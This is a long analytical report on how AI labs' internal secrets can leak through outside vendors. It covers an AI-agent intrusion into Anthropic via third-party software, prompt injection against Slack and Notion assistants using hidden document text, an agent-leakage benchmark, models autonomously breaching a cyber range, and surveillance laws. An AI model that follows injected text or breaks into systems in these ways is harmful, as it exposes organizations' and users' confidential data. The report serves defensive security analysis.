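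According to Cathedral's draft, its agents reached material including meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and that this access included business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude (Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

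Algorithmic secrets could have been exposed despite Anthropic's list of what stayed safe, because the transcripts and Slack messages could contain some. No public account describes the messages in any detail. The phrase "advanced models" could cover an unpublished technique, a known gap in a safeguard, or a complaint about a launch date.

It is also unclear how the agents got from sales or personnel software to Slack messages. The most likely of the five access paths is a connected app, but neither side has said whether the agents used an access token.

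An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company also switched off the affected products until their vendors confirmed a fix, informed federal officials, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

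Few victims of real breaches have reacted so fast. Disney, for example, took about two months. But the word "some" implies that other activity raised no alarm, and a program can copy many messages in a day. Anthropic's security staff may also have been unusually alert after several days of attempts on the company's own software.

### The dispute over rules and severity

Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several weaknesses in third-party products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the company's systems, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

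Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) points out that Cathedral's report is still a draft and that nobody has named the vendors or the flaws. Cathedral says it told the vendors and withheld their names for security reasons.

A rule like the one Graham cited is sensible because Anthropic has the right to invite attacks only on its own software. Unfortunately, this means a lab's bounty program mostly tests software the lab wrote, which is where Cathedral made no progress. Researchers who follow the rules will produce much less evidence about the vendors.

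The Post asked Alex Stamos to review Cathedral's report. He is chief information security officer at Cognition, an AI coding startup, and used to direct the Stanford Internet Observatory. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he acknowledged that the problem was hard. He called connecting third-party apps to company systems a huge problem for everyone (Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026)). Stamos works for neither Cathedral nor Anthropic, though Cognition, like Anthropic, sells coding tools. His is the only named outside assessment in these accounts.

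According to 凤凰网, an employee who had publicly resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, in September, objected to the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software, among other things, and wrote that technology this dangerous should not come out of a private company's Slack workspace.

Cathedral gains from the story because it sells AI-based security to companies and to the US government, and at least three federal agencies have hired it. Four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency founded it in 2026, and it has raised $160 million. One founder, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, as Yildirim notes. On November 2, a week after the Post's article, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defenses.

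Anthropic had reasons to play the test down. Its shares began trading on November 19, less than four weeks after the article appeared. The most reliable facts are therefore those that Anthropic confirmed against its own interest: outsiders failed to get into its internal systems directly, then got in through software it had bought.

### How far one test can be stretched

The test proves that this route into a leading lab was open in October 2026, but not how likely a typical attacker would be to succeed. Cathedral has not said how many other companies it tried. Getting into one lab out of ten would suggest a much lower success rate than getting into the only lab tested, though the newspaper story might be much the same in either case.

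An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that if young founders of a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. That description makes Cathedral sound more amateurish than it is. The company has $160 million and a former Pentagon data chief, and nobody has published what the test cost, so the test is poor evidence of what a hobbyist could do. The official's inference about states is more reasonable, because a major intelligence agency has more people and time than Cathedral had, and no reason to stop at the minimum.

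Cathedral says its researchers stopped early, so nobody knows how much text a thief could have collected before Anthropic cut off access, or whether any of it would have been as valuable as the training recipe in RAND's hypothetical Slack channel.

In a similar case in September 2026, self-described ethical hackers, with help from Anthropic's Claude, found flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Yildirim and 凤凰网 mention the episode only briefly, and neither says that OpenAI had authorized it. If employees discuss their research with ChatGPT, their chat histories could contain the same ideas as their Slack threads. OpenAI makes ChatGPT itself, so avoiding outside vendors would not have protected these accounts.

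### Assistants that obey the text they read

Cathedral's agents attacked the software around a workspace. Other researchers have obtained private data by misleading an assistant that was already inside one.

To answer a question, an AI assistant in Slack or Notion gathers messages and documents that the user has permission to see and passes them to a language model along with the question. The model receives all of this as text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions written in a document. Someone who can get the assistant to read their text may therefore be able to direct it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

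In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that someone with an ordinary account in a Slack workspace could get Slack's AI features to help extract a secret from a private channel that person could not open. Slack released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customers' data. In September 2025 researchers at another firm, CodeIntegrity, gave Notion's AI agent a document with text hidden from human readers. The agent then sent the researchers confidential details from the test workspace.

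These demonstrations used test data and do not establish that anyone has stolen a lab's secrets this way. Vendors can fix particular cases, as Slack did, but the underlying weakness is harder to remove because the assistant is designed to read text written by other people.

An ordinary permission check, like the one in OpenAI's data agent, does not help much against prompt injection, because the employee is allowed to see the document. The assistant fetches it properly and then misuses it.

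An outsider can steal data through the assistant only if they can get text into something it reads, it can read something secret, and it can send information out, such as through a web request or a message. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft, but labs may find each hard to give up. Outsiders constantly write to labs in emails, support tickets and shared channels. An assistant that could not read research notes, or could not search the web, would be much less useful to a researcher.

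In the invented example of the researcher and her training schedule, an attacker without her password could send a PDF to one of her colleagues in partnerships who has access to the same open Slack channel. If that colleague asks the assistant to summarize the PDF, hidden text in it might lead the assistant to look up her thread as well.

The programs that connect assistants to other services can have conventional flaws too. The firm Alt Security examined software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI assistants work with other systems. In controlled experiments, its researchers bypassed security checks in an Amazon Web Services product and found ways that flaws in AI tools could expose private networks. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes existed for five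 flaws the firm had made public, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none in late November. Alt Security did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The headline is a little unfair to Anthropic, since other companies wrote much of the software that follows the standard.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Assistants can also disclose too much when everyone involved is honest. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated office work. "CI" stands for contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who receives it and in what setting. For example, it is appropriate to send a salary to the payroll office but not to a customer.

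The benchmark has 125 tasks. In each one, an employee asks an AI agent to search emails, chats, calendars or meeting records and then write to someone. The search turns up four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see, for a total of 1,000 items. The sensitive ones include legal records, unfinished proposals, source code and passwords. The tasks divide equally among five kinds of recipient: a superior, a subordinate, a close colleague, someone elsewhere in the organization, and an outsider.

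Fu and colleagues scored each agent's final message in three ways:

- Leakage is the number of sensitive items disclosed, divided by the number of sensitive items in the task.
- A violation occurs if the message discloses at least one sensitive item.
- Conveyance is the number of needed items passed on, divided by the number of needed items.

They tested nine models. The table gives results for five of them, as percentages.

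| Model | Tasks with a violation | Violations when writing to an outsider | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 11.2 | 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1 | 19.1 | 14.6 | 96.2 |
| Grok-3 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 26.7 | 95.0 |

The most quoted range, 16 to 51 percent, is the share of tasks in which at least one sensitive item leaked. The share of sensitive items that leaked was much lower, at 6 to 27 percent. GPT-5 leaked 11.2 percent of sensitive items, or about 0.45 of the four in each task. It leaked something in 27.8 percent of tasks, so a message that leaked anything disclosed about 1.6 items on average.

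DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to disclose more sensitive information, with a correlation of about 0.4. A lab that chooses an assistant for its thorough reports may therefore get one that is more likely to leak sensitive information.

Most models were more careful with outsiders than with people in their own company, and they disclosed significantly more to superiors than to subordinates. The results for outsiders are the relevant ones for secrets leaving a lab. Disclosures to colleagues matter when a lab tries to keep teams' information apart. With only 25 tasks for each kind of recipient, a single task changes a violation rate by four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

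Ordinary working habits made the results worse. Violations rose when the simulated user told GPT-5 to be thorough. When the user also listed sources to consult without checking them for sensitive material, the violation rate nearly doubled and the agent passed on less of the necessary information. Violations also became more common as tasks grew from one item of each kind to twelve of each, although the agent disclosed a smaller share of the items in larger tasks. The largest tasks had 24 relevant items, far fewer than a real workspace contains.

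Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller models failing to notice sensitive details in long documents. More reasoning barely changed GPT-5's results. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its violation rate from 27.8 to 21.3 percent, but also lowered conveyance from 93 to 81 percent.

These rates are not a forecast for any real company. Half of the items in a standard task are sensitive, far more than an employee would normally encounter. GPT-5.2 both generated the office data and judged the disclosures, and it agreed with human judges 83 to 91 percent of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those that labs now use. Newer models may disclose fewer sensitive items, but the comparison of the GPT-4.1 versions is a reason not to assume that more capable models will do so.

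Even a much lower disclosure rate could matter because people use assistants so often. Suppose 1,000 employees each send one assistant-written message a week to somebody outside the lab, and the assistant discloses something sensitive a hundredth as often as GPT-5 did with outsiders. At that rate, about 0.17 percent, the 52,000 messages sent each year would produce roughly 87 disclosures. Most would probably be trivial, such as a colleague's travel plans. The lab would have trouble finding the few that were not, because no intruder would have set off an alarm.

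### The price of a skilled intruder

Cathedral relied on AI agents, which have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the hacking ability of advanced models on simulated company networks. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

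An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network as recently as April. A model can now do a task that no tested model could do before, for less than the price of a night in many hotels.

The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. The absence of defenders matters a lot, because Anthropic's monitoring caught some of Cathedral's activity and the company ended the intrusion within a day. Vendors like Slack and Google also employ people to watch for intruders, and their systems may differ considerably from a simulated company's.

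Results outside the laboratory are more modest. Yildirim describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and got into more than 100. It is unclear how much data, if any, was stolen. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, and it disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during tests (Chowdhary).

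At $168 a run, $1,000 pays for five intrusion attempts by a model that can do original security research. This weakens an assumption in RAND's threat model, which counts an attacker with $1,000 as an amateur. The amateur would still need access to a model without working safeguards. The companies that make the strongest models try to prevent such access but do not always succeed, as when a group got into Claude Mythos through a contractor's account.

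The price could matter most to an attacker who wants one lab's secrets and does not care which vendor they come from. One run against each of 300 vendors would cost about $50,000 at the institute's median, a twentieth of the budget RAND assumes for a criminal group or industrial spy. Real vendors would be harder to breach than an undefended simulation, and many runs would fail or attract attention. But the attacker needs only one success at a vendor that holds research text. Most published breach counts date from before anyone could buy attempts this cheaply.

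## What governments can compel a vendor to hand over

Cathedral's agents had to search for weaknesses in Anthropic's outside software. A government with authority over a vendor can instead order it to produce the data. Several countries have laws that allow this, and they differ in who can receive an order, who approves it and whether the customer finds out. A lab's exposure also depends on where the vendor's employees and subcontractors live, because a government can pressure people in its territory even if the vendor is headquartered elsewhere.

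### Criminal investigations in the United States

Most of the labs' known vendors are American, so the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how federal and state investigators can get a customer's data from them. The Act covers companies that let users send messages or that store and process data for the public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* gives email and cloud storage as examples and excludes companies that merely interact with the internet, such as certain online shops. Slack and Google Workspace easily fit the description. A ticket tracker or transcription service probably does too, since it stores text for its customers.

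Investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of a workspace. A judge must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a particular crime, and the warrant must specify what the vendor must disclose. As written, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* still lets investigators get some stored content with a subpoena, or with a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant, if they notify the customer. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists a warrant or its local equivalent as a condition for disclosing any content. A subpoena is enough for basic records such as names, payment details and login times.

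Investigators with a warrant don't have to tell the customer, but the vendor may unless a judge forbids it. The U.S. Code (2018) lists five grounds for such a gag order, including danger to a person's life and the likely destruction of evidence. The last ground, "otherwise seriously jeopardizing an investigation", is broad. The judge decides how long the order lasts, and Justice Department policy generally limits it to a year.

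Before they have a warrant, investigators can tell a vendor to preserve a copy of the data for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. If the lab deletes a chat thread in the meantime, the vendor still has the copy. The lab cannot sue a vendor for complying with a valid order.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 established that these powers cover data stored abroad. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over email held in Ireland. The act requires a vendor under US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Choosing a vendor's European data center therefore doesn't protect a lab's data from American warrants. A foreign vendor with enough business in the United States may have to comply as well. Whether an American parent company controls data held by its foreign subsidiary depends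 on the facts of the case.

The act also lets a vendor challenge an order that would make it break another country's law. It can do so only when the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, so this provision would not help an American lab.

*Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) advises prosecutors to ask a business for its own data before they go to its cloud vendor, if this is practical and would not compromise the investigation. The business's lawyers can then raise objections, as they could if the data were on its own servers. The guidance accepts going straight to the vendor if, for example, the business is devoted mainly to crime or investigators have nobody there they can trust. So a lab would probably know if one of its users were being investigated, but might not know if its own executives were.

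The Justice Department's stated policy is not to use the act to take foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American ones, but section 2703 itself makes no exception for trade secrets. A warrant in a fraud case could require a vendor to hand over a thread about a training method just because the suspect took part in it.

### National security letters and section 702

The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The vendor must then supply a customer's name, address and length of service, and in some cases billing records. The FBI can forbid the vendor to mention the letter, though the vendor may challenge the letter or the gag in court. The FBI can't use a letter to get the contents of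 messages, so it could learn that somebody has an account but not what they wrote about a training run.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the contents of communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. Agencies then choose the targets themselves and send directives to vendors. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law permanently bars vendors from disclosing that a FISA order exists, even to the customer.

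In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of an electronic communication service provider, which already included telephone companies, communication services and remote computing services. The amendment, in the House Rules Committee's *Definition of Electronic Communication Service Provider*, added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. The matching definition in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government* excludes businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants.

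The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argues that almost every US business fits the new wording. It quotes Marc Zwillinger, who advised the court in the case that led to the amendment, as saying that the drafters used overly broad language because they would not name the kind of provider they had in mind. *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, by the advocacy group Restore the Fourth, explains that the government has since narrowed how it applies the definition but has kept the details secret.

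The new definition matters less for workplace software than the dispute might suggest, because Slack and Google were already providers under the old one. It matters more for companies that supply them, such as a firm that rents out server space or an outside help desk with access to the machines. Read literally, it could also cover a lab that runs its own chat server.

The main protection for American labs is the limit on whom agencies may target. They may not target an American company or anyone inside the United States, and they may not target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for reading an American's messages. But a lab's London office might employ people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Agencies could target such an employee if they expected to obtain foreign intelligence, and they would then also collect what American colleagues had written to that person.

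Foreign labs that use American vendors have much less protection. Microsoft says a presidential directive prohibits using section 702 for industrial espionage or to give American businesses a commercial advantage. But a president can change that directive, and an agency that wanted to know how close a Chinese lab was to a dangerous capability could reasonably describe its purpose as national security.

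Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorizations remain valid until their own expiry dates. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved the current one in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027. Michigan Public (2026) reported when the law lapsed that vendors still have to comply. The Brennan Center puts the fine for refusing at $250,000 a day or more.

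The government wants Congress to restore the law, and some members hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) lists Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among the supporters of a quick renewal. The incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the program, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Congress had not settled the question by November 18. The best-known reform proposal would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, but this requirement would not protect a lab's foreign employees.

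If Congress lets the current authorization expire, agencies will need a separate court order for each target. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary researcher in a London office would rarely meet that test.

### China's intelligence and data laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can ask for this help without a court's approval. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. The law does not require anyone to notify customers when an agency obtains their data.

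China's Data Security Law of 2021 more specifically requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The law calls for strict approval procedures, but the government itself grants the approval. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official permission. A vendor with a customer's files on a server in China could therefore receive an American warrant that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law.

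A third rule covers software flaws rather than customer data. Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China, including software, have had to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, without being asked. The government may therefore learn of a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. The rule also restricts sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

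In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a great many programs, and reported it to Log4j's volunteer maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' greater use of unknown flaws. That inference is plausible, but Microsoft did not trace any particular attack to a report made under the rule.

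Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law extends. In a 2018 opinion given to American regulators on behalf of the equipment maker Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not authorize the government to make Huawei plant spying tools in its products, and that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. The firm relied on the requirement that cooperation be "in accordance with law" and on a clause protecting the rights of individuals and organizations.

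Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that this reading missed how the state works. A Chinese company that received a demand from a security agency could not contest it in an independent court, whatever the statute permitted. Clarke's point is more useful for estimating risk, since a lab needs to know what an engineer or company would do under pressure. It also means that repealing the intelligence law would remove little of the danger, because officials could still threaten a company's license or an employee's family.

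The statute does not settle the question. It applies to "citizens" without saying where they must be, and it lets intelligence agencies work inside and outside China. A company incorporated in California is not a Chinese organization even if a Chinese company owns it, but the owner could come under pressure to use its control. China's foreign ministry denies that the government asks companies or individuals to provide data from abroad in violation of local law.

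Much of this argument concerns Chinese companies, while the labs mostly buy from American ones. An American vendor is most clearly exposed through staff and subcontractors who live in China, because Chinese police can reach them under any reading of the law. Chinese officials might also approach a Chinese citizen who works at the vendor's Seattle office, or that person's relatives, but they could not enforce an order in Seattle, and nationality alone is poor evidence that someone would cooperate.

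### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The UK, Australia and the EU also claim authority over vendors based elsewhere:

| | UK: Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Australia: Assistance and Access Act 2018 | EU: e-Evidence Regulation 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Communications and online services with users in the UK | Almost any online service with a user in Australia | Communication, hosting and similar services offered in the EU |
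| Purpose | National security, serious crime, or economic well-being where it bears on national security | National security and serious crime | Criminal cases; for content, mostly offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years |
| Who approves | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | The head of an agency, or two ministers if the vendor must build something new; reading content also takes a separate warrant | A judge or court, for content |
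| Is the customer told? | Normally not | Normally not | Yes, though the authorities can delay notice |
| Data held abroad | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The British and Australian laws let officials require a company to change its technology as well as hand over stored data. Under the UK act, a technical capability notice can require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

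In the best-known example, a leak revealed that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users in other countries. The Washington Post reported the order in February 2025. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users later that month and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that the UK had dropped the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users.

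Apple's dispute concerned consumers' backups, but the same power could apply to a vendor of workplace software. Customers can learn little about such orders from official sources. In Apple's case, the law prevented the company from confirming that the first order existed.

Australia's law forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. Critics feared that officials might secretly order a single employee to build a way into a company's product. The government replied that notices go to the company, not to individual employees.

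The EU regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, is narrower than the other two because it covers only criminal evidence. Its rule for business data resembles the American guidance but is binding. Investigators must normally approach the company that controls the data. They may go to its vendor only if they can't identify that company or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

The UK and Australia also have CLOUD Act agreements with the United States that let their investigators send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American vendors, without going through an American judge. These orders may not intentionally target US persons or anyone located in the United States, which rules out targeting an American lab. However, British authorities can order Google DeepMind itself to hand over data, because its headquarters are in London.

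### What transparency reports reveal

Several vendors publish counts of the demands they receive. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 requests from law enforcement worldwide for data belonging to business, government and educational customers, compared with 27,412 for consumers' data. It disclosed the contents of customers' files or messages in 45 of the 190 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. In another 49 it disclosed only records such as account names and internet addresses. It disclosed nothing in the remaining 96, in some cases because it persuaded investigators to ask the customer instead.

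The number of requests Microsoft counted changed little, from 173 in the second half of 2024 to 168 in the first half of 2025. Content disclosures rose from 26 to 45 over the year, but with numbers this small, a few large investigations could account for the increase.

Cross-border orders are even rarer. In the latest period, Microsoft gave American investigators content that three foreign business customers had stored outside the United States, compared with five customers in the second half of 2024.

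Salesforce, which owns Slack, receives fewer requests. Its *H2 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) lists 57 for the half-year, 48 of them from the United States, and 12 cases in which the company disclosed content. Slack's *Data Request Overview* refers readers to Salesforce for these statistics, but Salesforce's figures do not separate Slack from its sales software. The Salesforce report also seems carelessly edited. It gives two date ranges for the same figures and lists a request from Czechoslovakia, which broke up at the end of 1992.

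Both companies say they try to refer investigators to the customer and notify customers unless the law forbids it. But gag orders can be common. Microsoft told Congress in 2021 that it had received up to 3,500 secret demands a year for five years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*. That figure covers all its users, and Microsoft does not say how many of the 45 recent content disclosures came with a gag order.

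The figures for national security demands are much vaguer, because American law allows companies to publish only ranges. Microsoft received between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. Even with 499 orders, that is an average of at least 67 accounts per order. Microsoft does not separate business accounts from personal ones. Salesforce reports a combined range of 0 to 249 for FISA orders and national security letters.

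British law has a similar rule. Microsoft reports that it received between 500 and 999 British orders for content under the data agreement in the first half of 2025. It can publish such figures only after a six-month delay.

A lab can conclude that criminal investigators seldom take business customers' content from Microsoft or Salesforce, but not that intelligence agencies seldom do. A transparency report would also miss a demand the company never heard about, such as one a foreign security service made privately to an engineer.

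### A US lab, a US vendor and an engineer in China

Suppose the researcher with the training schedule works for a lab in San Francisco, and the lab's chat vendor is also American. The vendor employs a support engineer in China who can open customers' workspaces to fix problems. The thread is on a server in Virginia.

In a criminal case, the United States can use a warrant to order the vendor to produce the thread. It has no practical way to serve an order on the engineer, but it doesn't need to, because the vendor controls the data.

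China has little direct leverage over the vendor's American headquarters unless the company has business in China that officials can threaten. But it can order the engineer to help. The engineer could open the workspace with a normal login, copy the thread and say nothing. The engineer might be detained for refusing but would probably be fired at worst for complying, because American police cannot make an arrest in China. The vendor would receive no order to contest, and its logs might show only a routine support session.

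If the engineer works for a subcontractor, China can order that company too. The lab may not even know that the subcontractor exists.

If the engineer were in London, the formal rules would give the lab more protection. The UK could serve an order on the vendor's British subsidiary if a minister and a judicial commissioner approved it. But American law generally forbids an American vendor from giving the contents of messages to a foreign government, and the exception for data agreements does not cover orders aimed at an American lab. The vendor would then face conflicting legal duties and could raise the conflict in court. The outcome would be similar in Australia.

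A government can get from a vendor's engineer in its country only what that engineer can access. That is little if the engineer sees only a customer's description of a fault, but it is the whole archive if the engineer can open any workspace, even when every server is in Virginia. For this risk, the location of staff with access therefore matters more than the location of the data.

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department's rules did not let foreigners handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts. An engineer in China described the work to be done, and the escort typed the commands into the department's systems.

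The escorts often had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers but had no real way to tell whether a command was malicious. Within days of the report, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica later reported that the company had used similar arrangements for other federal agencies, and that a team in China maintained SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product.

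The case shows that a leading vendor could rely on staff in China even for military systems, and that its safeguard depended on people who could not judge what they were approving. ProPublica did not show that China had obtained any data through these engineers. An AI lab has less bargaining power than the Defense Department and might not get escorts at all. If an engineer on the SharePoint team found a flaw, Chinese officials might claim a right to be told under the two-day reporting rule, although it is uncertain how the rule applies to an American company's product.

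### Lawful demands and espionage

The same act can be a legal duty in one country and a serious crime in another. If the engineer copied the thread for a Chinese intelligence agency, the agency could call it lawful cooperation, while an American prosecutor could call it economic espionage. The copying would fall under both compelled disclosure and misuse by vendor staff on the list of access paths.

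The distinction still matters to a lab because a lawful order to the vendor goes through the vendor's legal department, which can object, narrow the request and include it in a published count. A government's secret approach to an employee avoids these checks. The lab's best hope is then that the vendor notices unusual access, just as it would be if the employee had been bribed or was merely curious.

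American agencies can serve legal orders on American vendors, so they seldom need to hack them. China has no such authority over a server in Virginia, so it has more reason to recruit an insider or hack the vendor, as a group linked to China did when it broke into Microsoft-hosted email in 2023. The number of legal demands is therefore a poor measure of how much China obtains.

Proving that a government was behind a theft is also hard, as the failed espionage charges against Linwei Ding showed. A written order from an intelligence agency would be strong evidence, but American prosecutors would probably never see it.

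### Internal messages in civil lawsuits

Private opponents in an American lawsuit can also get a lab's internal messages through discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents vendors from giving the contents of messages to private parties, so the opponent demands them from the lab, which must search its own workspace and hand over what it finds. This differs from compelled disclosure by a vendor because the lab knows about the demand and can fight it. Discovery would apply equally to messages on the lab's own servers.

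Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made a lot of this kind of material public. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its move away from its original nonprofit structure. Court filings included emails from its early years, testimony by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and entries from the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. These mostly concern money, control and the founders' motives, and don't contain a usable training method. But Musk also owns xAI, so OpenAI had to give internal documents to a competitor's lawyers. Courts usually handle this with protective orders, which can restrict the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts.

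Copyright cases have involved messages more closely related to research. In early 2025, a court unsealed messages in which Meta's employees discussed downloading pirated books to train its models. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give a group of authors internal messages, including some from Slack, about why it had deleted two datasets of books from a pirate library. Knowing which data a lab uses, and why, can help a rival, but these cases revealed much more about the labs' legal problems than about how to build a better model.

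Lawsuits can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025 the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, because news publishers might need them as evidence. The order lasted until September. It covered users' conversations, but a party to a lawsuit must also preserve relevant workplace messages.

Such disclosures can benefit the public as well as the lab's rivals. If a lab publicly described a model as safe while its engineers wrote the opposite in Slack, a lawsuit might be the only way for the public to find out. The lab would still have a strong case for sealing some safety-relevant material, such as a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards.

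### Whether governments have used these powers on an AI lab

No public case shows a government using any of these laws to obtain an AI lab's algorithmic secrets or safety-relevant plans from a vendor.

Governments have asked labs for information directly. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the US Federal Trade Commission had sent to OpenAI as part of a consumer protection investigation. The commission asked how OpenAI trained its models, where it got its data and how it assessed risks before a release. Some of the answers would presumably include algorithmic secrets or safety-relevant plans. The commission could request them without going through a vendor such as Slack, and OpenAI could negotiate over what it provided.

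Investigators have also sought user data from an AI lab in its role as a vendor. In October 2025, Forbes reported that US investigators had obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user and provide data about the account. They wanted information about a criminal suspect, not about how ChatGPT works.

The lack of a public case involving a vendor is better evidence that some legal powers haven't been used against AI labs than that others haven't. Microsoft disclosed business customers' content to criminal investigators 45 times in half a year, across all its customers, so few of those disclosures are likely to have involved a handful of AI labs. Gag orders in criminal cases usually expire, after which the vendor can tell the customer. FISA's secrecy is permanent, and neither China nor an engineer who had cooperated with it would have any reason to disclose a request. The public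 record would therefore probably look the same whether or not a government had used FISA or Chinese law against a lab.

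## Self-hosting and customer-held keys

A lab has two main ways to limit what a vendor can read, lose or hand over. It can self-host, running the software on servers it controls, or it can leave encrypted data with the vendor and control the key. Several labs now run their own systems for code, mostly for reasons other than secrecy, but much of their chat and many of their documents remain with vendors.

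### The work that moves to the lab

Self-hosting gives the lab's own staff four jobs that the vendor used to do.

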